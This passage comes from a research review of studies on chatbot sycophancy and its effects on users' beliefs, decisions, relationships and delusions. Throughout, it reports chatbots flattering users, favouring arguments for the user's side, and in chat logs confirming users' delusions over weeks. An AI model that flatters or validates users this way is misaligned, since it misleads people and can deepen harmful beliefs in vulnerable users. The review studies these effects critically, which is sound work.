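Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to improve the situation and change their own behavior. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings, all on 7-point scales, differed between people who got agreeable replies and people who got critical ones.

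| Experiment | How right they felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, one reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Own conflict, eight-round chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Lee also reports an exploratory result: 75% of people in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the agreeable one.

These differences are much larger than those in the political experiments, but neither comparison had a no-chat control. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the critical replies in the imagined conflicts came from a model told to criticize the user politely. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot had instructions to condemn what the user had done. Some of the one-point difference may come from criticism making people feel less right. The experiment can't show how much, or whether agreement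 made anyone feel more right than they would have without a chat.

It is also unclear how many participants became more entrenched, because they rated themselves only after the conversation, and the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts so that people's views could change. If someone suspected that they had treated a friend badly and the chatbot persuaded them that they hadn't, their rating would be higher than if the chatbot had criticized them, even though it had overturned their original belief. The rating also measured how right people thought they were, not how certain they were, so "conviction" in the paper's abstract is a looser term than certainty.

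As in the political experiments, a reply's content mattered more than its style. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies to the imagined conflicts in a warm, casual style and others in a more machine-like one, but the difference in style had no significant effect on participants' judgments. The Decoder reports that in a further experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human didn't protect them from its influence.

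The agreeable chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. This omission resembles the selective use of facts in the political experiments. Someone who has excluded a friend from a party can become surer that they were right because the chatbot praises their reasons, or because it doesn't mention how the friend might have felt. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so they couldn't say how much of the effect it explains.

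Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Some users of the agreeable chatbot described it as objective or fair, about as often as users of the critical one did. So users again failed to notice an agreeable chatbot's bias, although here the critical chatbot didn't seem especially biased to its users either.

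### Looking up political facts

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found no sign that telling chatbots to be sycophantic made a difference. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked British participants to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four. Researchers could use the ratings for the other two subjects to see how answers changed without research.

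In the main experiment, 584 people used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and 563 used a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by similar amounts. The changes were small, less than 0.2 points on a 7-point scale.

A separate experiment with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to be sycophantic or persuasive. The sycophantic version received the participant's answers to ten opinion questions and instructions to be "as sycophantic as possible", defer to the user as an expert and say whatever they wanted to hear. People's beliefs changed about as much with these versions as with the ordinary one. The results were also similar for political opinions and for trust in politicians, experts and the media.

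The evidence that sycophancy made no difference is inconclusive. The researchers decided in advance to treat any effect between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The estimated difference between the specially instructed chatbots and the ordinary one was 0.03, with a 95% range of −0.06 to 0.12. To show that a difference is negligible, the whole range would normally have to fall between −0.05 and 0.05, but it extends beyond both ends. In the main experiment, the estimated effect of doing research at all was 0.26, so the data are compatible with a difference almost half that size. The comparison between chatbots and web search has the same problem, with a range of −0.09 to 0.13.

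Luettgau and colleagues also measured what they called extremism, but their measure couldn't detect most forms of it. They counted how often people's answers crossed 3.5, switching between disagreeing and agreeing with a political statement. The table compares this count with attitude extremity, which is an answer's distance from the scale's actual midpoint of 4.

| Answer before and after | Change in attitude extremity | Counted as a change in extremism? |
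|---|---|---|
| 5, then 7 | Up by 2 | No |
| 3, then 1 | Up by 2 | No |
| 5, then 3 | None | Yes |
| 4, then 3 | Up by 1 | Yes |

If a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme in the direction they already leaned, this measure would not detect it. The average opinions might not show it either, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether telling a chatbot to be sycophantic makes users' political opinions more extreme, and it didn't measure how certain they were.

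### Why the results differ

Rathje's and Luettgau's results seem to conflict largely because their experiments measured different things. Rathje's measured how far people's opinions were from the midpoint, while Luettgau's mainly measured whether people learned facts. A chatbot could teach someone that the UK government puts the cost of reoffending at more than £18 billion a year and also make that person's existing view of prison reform more extreme.

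The tasks also differed in how much evidence the chatbots could choose from. An agreeable chatbot can draw on many true facts to support someone who says they favor gun control, but it has fewer to choose from when someone asks what it costs to keep a person in prison, and a false answer to that question would be easier to check. The sycophantic chatbot in Luettgau's experiment also had information about the user's political opinions but not about which factual statements they believed, so it couldn't always identify the answer they would prefer. The researchers don't report whether the instructions changed what GPT-4o told people. Cheng and colleagues did check this, and found that their agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

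Alternatively, ordinary GPT-4o may already have been so sycophantic that further instructions made little difference. This would fit *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, in which the default chatbot and the one told to confirm people's guesses had similar effects. It fits the gun-control experiment less well, because the same model made people's views significantly more extreme only when told to agree. But a significant result for one chatbot and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that their effects differed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the two kinds of chatbot more directly and found that instructions to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence that ordinary chats produced.

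It is easier to explain why the effect was larger for personal conflicts than for politics. The gap between agreeable and critical chatbots was about 17% of the rating scale in the live conversations about personal conflicts, compared with about 5 percentage points of extremity in the gun-control experiment. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, but a chatbot's response may be the first outside opinion they get on a private quarrel. Cheng's critical chatbot was also harsher, since it condemned people's behavior instead of introducing them to other perspectives.

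Luettgau and colleagues' data could help settle part of the question, because they recorded each person's political opinions before and after the research. They could group people by initial leaning and test whether those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more extreme in that leaning than those who used the ordinary one. People's answers on subjects they didn't research would show how much their opinions drifted anyway.

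## Experiments with ordinary assistants

Most people use chatbots that have not been instructed to agree with them. These ordinary assistants still favor the user's side, but experiments have found little sign that they polarize people, and some have found that they reduce polarization. In a study of 30 kinds of decision, people with opposite leanings moved closer together after consulting a chatbot. In a study of policy opinions, conversations with a chatbot changed people's views but left the gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same.

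### Early studies of search

The first experiments compared chatbots with search engines, because people had long worried that the internet lets them find only what they already believe. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a controversial question and write a short essay about it. The questions were whether the government should provide universal health care, eliminate student debt, or fund "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. Participants used either a conventional search engine or a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic, and the chatbot had instructions to stay neutral. The experiment therefore tested whether conversation makes people's research more one-sided even when the answers aren't slanted.

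The researchers sorted participants' queries by whether they fit the person's existing view. For example, a question about the benefits of funding sanctuary cities would fit the view of someone who supports them. They scored one-sidedness as the percentage of queries that fit the person's view minus the percentage that went against it.

In a second experiment, another 148 people used chatbots slanted toward or against their own view. The researchers compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment. The table combines both experiments. The last column shows how much more people agreed with a new article on their own side than with one on the other side, on a 5-point scale.

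| Tool | People | One-sidedness of queries | Shift toward own side (6-point scale) | One-sidedness of essay | Preference for article on own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 40 | 1% | 0.03 | 35% | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 75 | 16% | 0.00 | 35% | 1.84 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 73 | 43% | 0.27 | 52% | 2.44 |
| Opposing chatbot | 75 | 12% | 0.08 | 16% | 1.51 |

People asked the neutral chatbot more one-sided questions than they typed into the search engine. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about half a question per person, since most people asked three or four. Search engine users could also be selective in choosing which results to open. They clicked an average of 4.5 links to articles on their own side and 3.3 to articles on the other, so comparing only the queries exaggerates how much more selective the chatbot users were.

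Neutral chatbots didn't make people's opinions more extreme or their essays more one-sided than web search did. Chatbot users did show a stronger preference than web search users for the article that supported their own side, which might make them harder to persuade later. But nobody rated the articles without first using one of the two tools, so we can't tell whether the chatbot increased this preference or web search reduced it.

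The agreeing chatbot had a much larger effect on people's questions. Its users also shifted slightly toward their own side, although the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The effect on questions supports one step in the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, from getting support to voicing the view again. Some of these questions may have been replies to the chatbot's own suggestions. For example, one participant said yes to an apparent offer of information and asked for the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities. The opposing chatbot did little to make people's questions more balanced.

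A year later, in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) described a related danger: a chatbot gives people false information that suits their beliefs, and they don't check it. They asked 50 people in India and 64 students in Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQ+ politicians had held various offices in their country. About half used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and the rest used Google. In India, ChatGPT users got 15 of 75 answers right and Google users got 70 of 75. In Ireland, ChatGPT users got 10 of 136 right and Google users got 61 of 120.

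The researchers then interviewed 23 of the participants. Only 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users had checked its answers, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users. Several of those who hadn't checked found the false answers plausible because they fit what they already thought. One was told that India had four openly LGBTQ+ members of parliament, when it had none, and attributed the number to growing social acceptance.

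These interviews are good evidence that people accept a chatbot's errors when the errors seem plausible, but weak evidence that this entrenches their beliefs. Jacob and colleagues didn't measure beliefs before and after the task. Their participants were broadly sympathetic to LGBTQ+ causes, so there was no opposing group to compare them with. Many of the errors also went against what sympathetic users would have hoped to hear. On two of the three Indian questions, 31 of the 47 wrong answers denied that India had ever elected an LGBTQ+ politician to the office in question. The Google users may also have checked more because they had to compare several websites, whereas the chatbot gave a single confident answer. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and today's assistants would make far fewer of these mistakes, but that could make users even less likely to check.

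### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether an ordinary assistant pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made 10 decisions, drawn at random from 30 kinds that economists often study. They might divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, choose how much money to give a stranger, estimate someone's tax bill, or say whether they would support a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. In most of the tasks, their choices affected their pay.

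For each decision, participants read a description and said which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They then decided without a chat about a third of the time. Otherwise, they first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. Half of these chats used a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and half used one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Every participant made some decisions under each condition.

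In one conversation, the baseline chatbot supported a participant's leaning but also gave them reasons to reconsider. The participant was leaning toward signing up for a lot of paid jobs, each of which involved counting the 1s in a table of numbers. The chatbot said that more jobs would bring in more money, but warned that repetitive counting often takes longer than people expect. It worked out that 20 tables would pay $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes of work. The participant agreed that it sounded tedious and settled on 10 tables.

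To measure sycophancy across all of the roughly 10,000 conversations, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones the chatbot raised. Claude agreed with human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the participant's leaning. Overall, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it.

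The table shows the results for decisions. Each gap is the difference between people who initially leaned opposite ways, measured in standard deviations of the control group.

| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | n/a | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between final decisions | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap in confidence about which side was right | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

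The baseline chatbot reduced the gap between decisions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People on both sides moved toward each other by similar amounts. Making the chatbot more sycophantic significantly weakened this convergence, leaving a gap that was not significantly different from the gap with no chat.

The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and 10 of these met a lenient test of significance (p < 0.10). Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, met the same test for divergence. With 30 tasks, we would expect one or two such results in each direction by chance.

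The main figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and most people chose the one they were already leaning toward. In these tasks, anything that makes people choose more randomly will bring the groups' choices closer together, even if people learned nothing from the chatbot. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' confidence in each option, the convergence fell to about 0.13, which was still clearly different from zero.

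Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But when asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's decisions, 82.3% predicted divergence, and only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The researchers had just answered a question about sycophancy, which may have led some to expect a stronger effect from it.

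### Why the decisions converged

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful, though slanted, information. On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, such as the size of a tax bill, the errors of people who used the baseline chatbot were about 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chat. If two people make opposite mistakes and both get closer to the right answer, they also get closer to each other.

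What the chatbot said in each conversation fits this explanation. Decisions converged more when it stated more facts and when a larger share of its arguments opposed the user's leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number near that answer. These correlations may not be causal, because what the chatbot says depends partly on the user. Someone who is having doubts may ask about the drawbacks of their choice, hear more opposing arguments and then change their mind, but they might have changed it anyway.

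The researchers found little support for other explanations of the convergence. It wasn't related to how many questions the chatbot asked or how long people chatted, and the latter suggests it probably didn't come from having more time to think. Flattery didn't seem to make criticism easier to accept, since opposing arguments had about the same effect whether or not they came with many supporting ones.

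They also found no sign that opposing arguments had more effect than supporting ones. If anything, supporting arguments had slightly more. Persuasive arguments theory would predict the reverse if people already knew the case for their own side, but perhaps the participants hadn't thought about these decisions long enough to know the arguments on either side.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to be sycophantic and discount their advice accordingly, as users do in the paper's theoretical model. As evidence, they note that the baseline chatbot reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among those who used it less. Frequent users may have learned how much to discount. But they also rated the chats considerably more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight.

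With the baseline chatbot, people also became more certain that they had made the best choice, both on tasks with a correct answer and on tasks that depended on their own preferences. This was at least partly justified on the tasks with a correct answer, because their answers had improved, but nobody can tell whether it was justified on the preference tasks.

That certainty was about the final decision, so a better measure of entrenchment is how sure people were that the right choice was on the side they first leaned toward. In the task about giving money to a stranger, for example, participants said how sure they were that the right amount was above or below $1.50. The baseline chatbot didn't increase the gap in this confidence between the two sides, but the more sycophantic one increased it by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. So the more sycophantic chatbot entrenched people's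 initial leanings in the sense of making them more certain, though it didn't make their choices more extreme.

This result, which appears only in an appendix, brings the experiment's findings closer to those of Rathje and colleagues, whose agreeable chatbot also made people more certain.

### Other models and users' preferences

The convergence would matter less if the chatbot in the experiment had been unusually balanced. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the chatbot given extra instructions. Newer models weren't noticeably more sycophantic than those released in 2024.

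This comparison covers only the models' first replies. In a longer conversation, a model may shift toward the user's view, as GPT-4o did in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied. Two models that give equally balanced first replies could therefore differ considerably by the tenth.

Participants showed no preference for the more sycophantic chatbot. After each chat, they rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use the same one for a later decision, knowing that their answer might count. About 65% wanted the same chatbot again. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version than for the baseline, a difference that could be chance, and people rated the sycophantic version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They more clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o and chose to keep it 5.6 percentage points more often.

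In contrast, people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred agreeable chatbots, but the alternative was a chatbot that disagreed with them. People may dislike being contradicted without wanting more praise than an ordinary assistant gives. The setting probably matters too. Someone making a decision with money at stake has a reason to prefer useful advice, while someone who has just quarreled with a friend may mainly want to hear that they were right.

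### Short chats about new decisions

This experiment's biggest limitation as a test of entrenchment is that most participants had no long-held belief to entrench. They read about an unfamiliar decision, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they leaned a moment later. The remote-work user may have held their view for years, argued for it at work and come to see it as part of who they are. An argument that moves someone from $2 to $1.50 in a game with a stranger may not change a belief like that.

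Few of the 30 tasks touched on politics or identity. The question about incomes and inflation was one of the closest, but it described a hypothetical policy not linked to any party. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but the evidence for convergence on moral tasks alone is weak. The estimate was 0.07 standard deviations of convergence, and the data are compatible with effects from about 0.21 of convergence to 0.07 of divergence. The researchers say sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions more closely tied to identity.

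The conversations were also simpler than many real ones. The average chat lasted three minutes and contained about nine messages. The researchers supplied an opening message that described the decision and the participant's leaning without reasons or emotion, and participants sent it unchanged about 86% of the time. The standard opening made the conversations easy to compare, but a user who opens with a passionate argument gives a chatbot much more to agree with.

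The researchers instructed the chatbot to keep its replies to around two sentences and told it that it was taking part in research. Neither instruction seems to have made it less sycophantic. When they removed each one and generated new first replies, the share of supporting arguments barely changed. They couldn't use this method to test whether longer replies would have affected people's decisions differently.

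Convergence was about as strong in participants' last five decisions as in their first five, so they didn't become more easily swayed over the hour. But each decision was a new one, so the experiment also couldn't show what happens when someone returns to the same subject repeatedly. The chatbot had no information about participants beyond what they typed, and no memory of past conversations to help it predict what they wanted to hear.

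### Policy opinions after a conversation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied beliefs that people are more likely to hold before the conversation. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, benefits, voting rules, energy and the regulation of chatbots. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel instead. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

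The researchers compared the results with those of four deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public give their opinions, read balanced materials, discuss the issues in small mixed groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then give their opinions again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider the issues properly.

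The chatbots changed people's views. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed theirs. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 on questions about AI, regardless of direction. Some of that movement would probably have happened anyway, but it was significantly larger than in the control group. The average shift on each proposal also tended to resemble the shift in the deliberative polls, which was not true of the control group.

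But the conversations didn't reproduce the polls' effect on disagreement.

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Change in the spread of opinions on US politics (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The partisan gap shrank in the polls and stayed about the same after the chats. The overall spread of opinions rose slightly after the chats, but not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence of polarization.

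Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post about the study, offers sycophancy as a possible but uncertain reason why the chats didn't reduce disagreement. A sycophantic chatbot might give Democrats and Republicans different arguments about the same proposal, each suited to what they already thought. But even a perfectly balanced chatbot might not reduce disagreement as much as a deliberative poll, where people also meet their opponents, read the same materials and hear from experts. Researchers could test whether sycophancy was responsible by having people discuss the same proposals with an ordinary chatbot and a less agreeable one, and seeing whether the partisan gap shrank more with the second.

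### How views can move without polarizing

An assistant can change many people's minds without changing the gap between political camps. Suppose two Democrats and two Republicans rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after talking to an assistant. The table shows three ways their ratings might change.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between party averages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
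| Before the chat | 7 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Everyone moves up by 1 | 8 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| The outer two move inward | 6 and 5 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Everyone moves away from the midpoint | 8 and 4 | 6 and 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

If everyone moves up by 1, the chatbot has influenced all four people without polarizing them. This could happen if it gives everyone much the same facts or the same political slant. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. Such influence may be a serious concern, but it isn't an echo of the user's own view.

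At least some of the movement that Hewitt and colleagues found was of this kind. If every shift had moved people further toward their own side, the shifts would have partly canceled out, and there would be no obvious reason for the averages to resemble those of the deliberative polls.

The last row shows why a steady partisan gap doesn't rule out entrenchment. All four people have become more extreme, but the gap between the parties is still 2 because each party had one person move up and one move down. The small rise in the spread of opinions is compatible with a mild version of this pattern, but also with people moving more or less at random.

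A better test would group people by their initial answer to each proposal instead of by party, much as Conlon and Schwardmann did for decisions. Hewitt and colleagues recorded everyone's answers before and after the chat, so their data could support this analysis.

Other evidence on political and moral beliefs is more limited. In the gun-control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase the extremity of people's views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people's judgments stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. The control chatbot had no effect, although people found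 it just as likable and convincing. But a study of 53 people could easily miss an effect in either direction as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann measured.

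## Effects of repeated use on individuals and populations

A single agreeable chat changes people's views only slightly, so the long-term danger depends on whether small changes add up. In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot raised extremity by the equivalent of about 0.16 points on a 7-point scale. If every chat added that much and nothing faded, a user would move a full point in about six chats. But if only 60% of the accumulated shift survived until the next chat, the total would go from 0.16 to 0.26 to 0.31 and never exceed

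0.16 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.4 points

That survival rate is realistic for chats about three weeks apart. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot gave some people a rosy account of social media and others a balanced one. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later. Later chats might have a smaller effect than the first if the chatbot runs out of new arguments, or a larger one if a feedback loop like the one Chandra and colleagues simulated develops.

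In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income when relevant. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect did not clearly grow from week to week. One open argument with a chatbot moved people about ten times as far. The quiet version had few chances to argue, since 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy.

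The experiment tested disagreement, whereas a chatbot that agrees has an advantage because users raise their own opinions. Still, the experiment suggests that most people don't discuss any one political issue with a chatbot often enough for small effects to build up. People who keep returning to the same subject would be most at risk.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated agreement directly by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing each time from 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked topics that involved possibly unwise behaviour by the user, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

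| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher from the start, and grew faster |
| Certainty about their own perspective | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating themselves above the average person | No significant difference |
| Preference for advice from close friends and family over the chatbot | Weaker by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale |
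| Satisfaction with their social interactions | Lower (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |

Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood increased over the three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against the idea that repeated agreeable chats make people surer of themselves in general, but it is weaker evidence about any particular belief, because participants rated their certainty about whatever they had just discussed. Someone who talked about a friendship on Monday and sleep on Wednesday was rating two different things. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a user who discussed the same quarrel, or the same view of remote work, 12 times.

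Unlike many current commercial assistants, the chatbot also had no record of users' earlier chats. The topics were personal, so the results may not apply to political topics.

The result for self-ratings differs from that of Rathje and colleagues, whose participants rated themselves further above average after an agreeable chat. Those participants rated themselves right after the chat, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the three weeks, so the boost may wear off.

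### Less contact with people who disagree

Agreement could entrench a view without making the user more certain of it. Suppose the user who worries about remote work would normally raise the subject with a sister who works from home and likes it. After a satisfying chat with a chatbot, the user doesn't bother. The belief persists because the sister never gets to object, though her objections might still change the user's mind.

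Ibrahim and colleagues found evidence for the start of this process. In one of their shorter studies, 228 people said what kinds of support they wanted from a chatbot or from someone close to them. They placed much more importance on getting care and validation from people than from AI. In another, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, and rated the sycophantic one higher on care and validation. They also rated it better at giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next, but no better at giving information.

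A third study asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to with their problem, then had them discuss the problem with one of the two chatbots. Users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26).

The evidence for the rest of the process is missing. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions but spent as much time with others. They may have stopped mentioning their problems to friends or discussed them as often as before. The researchers didn't report how often friends disagreed with participants. Friends often take our side too, so talking to them less may remove little disagreement.

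Another experiment, with 1,099 people, compared a single sycophantic chat about a conflict with a neutral one. It found that the sycophantic chat didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had found a large difference between the effects of agreeable and critical replies, and this result gives some reason to suspect that the critical chatbot produced part of that difference, though the two experiments measured different outcomes.

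People may also seek out agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, for three turns each. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no preference for extra sycophancy, but they were comparing it with an ordinary assistant, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed all validating language from their neutral chatbot.

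### Chat logs from people with delusions

The most alarming reports of repeated use concern people who became convinced over weeks of conversation that they had made a historic discovery or brought a chatbot to life. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 such users, most of them with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and used Google's Gemini to check every message for them. On a test sample, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

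Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages. The paper says in one passage that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Chatbots summarized what the user had said in 36% of their messages and attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 38%. They often did both at once, which is an extreme form of affirming paraphrase. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, the chatbot called the idea "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

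*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same people's logs to study who influenced whom. It estimates how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly this influence faded. The table shows the average estimates as multiples of the odds.

| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Replies until half the influence is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
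|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |
| The user's on their own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| The chatbot's on the user's messages | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| The user's on the chatbot's messages | 0.5 | × 1.3 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, though, it tended to keep doing so. Sycophancy may therefore start a spiral, which continues because the chatbot stays consistent with its earlier replies. If so, developers need to test both how often a chatbot gives a bad reply and whether it can recover afterward.

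A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. This shows that the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next ones, but it doesn't prove that they caused them. For example, if a conversation has turned to cosmic consciousness, both sides will produce strange messages until the subject changes. The chatbot's last message then helps to predict the user's next one simply because it shows that the subject hasn't changed. The labels also describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

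### How often, and because of what

These logs show that a spiral can happen, but not how often. Moore and colleagues recruited people, many through a support group, who said that chatbots had harmed them. They left out logs with no sign of delusions, so every log in the sample contains a spiral. Nobody knows how many other people had equally long and flattering conversations and came to no harm.

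We also can't tell from the logs whether the chatbots caused the delusions. If chatbots flatter almost everybody, almost every user who develops a delusion will have a log full of flattery, whatever caused the delusion. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. The chatbots clearly helped write the stories these people came to believe, but we can't tell whether the same people would have become deluded anyway, perhaps about something else.

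Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify a random sample of 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. The most common way this happened was by validating what the user already believed. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. Because these figures count conversations rather than people, a few heavy users could account for many of the cases. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so the study can't show whether anyone's beliefs grew stronger over several weeks.

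Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new symptoms in only 3 previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be especially vulnerable when the illness is just beginning.

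The true number is probably higher, since the search could find only cases where a clinician had learned about the chatbot use and recorded it. Bergson and colleagues say their rate of 0.013% is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure includes people whose symptoms are unrelated to chatbots, so the two aren't really comparable.

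Psychiatrists disagree about whether delusions linked to chatbot use need their own diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. One argument for a new diagnosis is that the reported cases look unusual, with prominent delusions but few hallucinations and little disordered speech. Another is that people have long had delusions about technology, but here the technology helps to build the delusion. A recognized diagnosis would also prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help researchers count cases. The arguments against are that existing diagnoses already allow for outside triggers and that the term "AI psychosis" assumes a cause nobody has established.

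*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode itself to substance use, but the chatbot may still have entrenched his delusions, even if it had no part in starting them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

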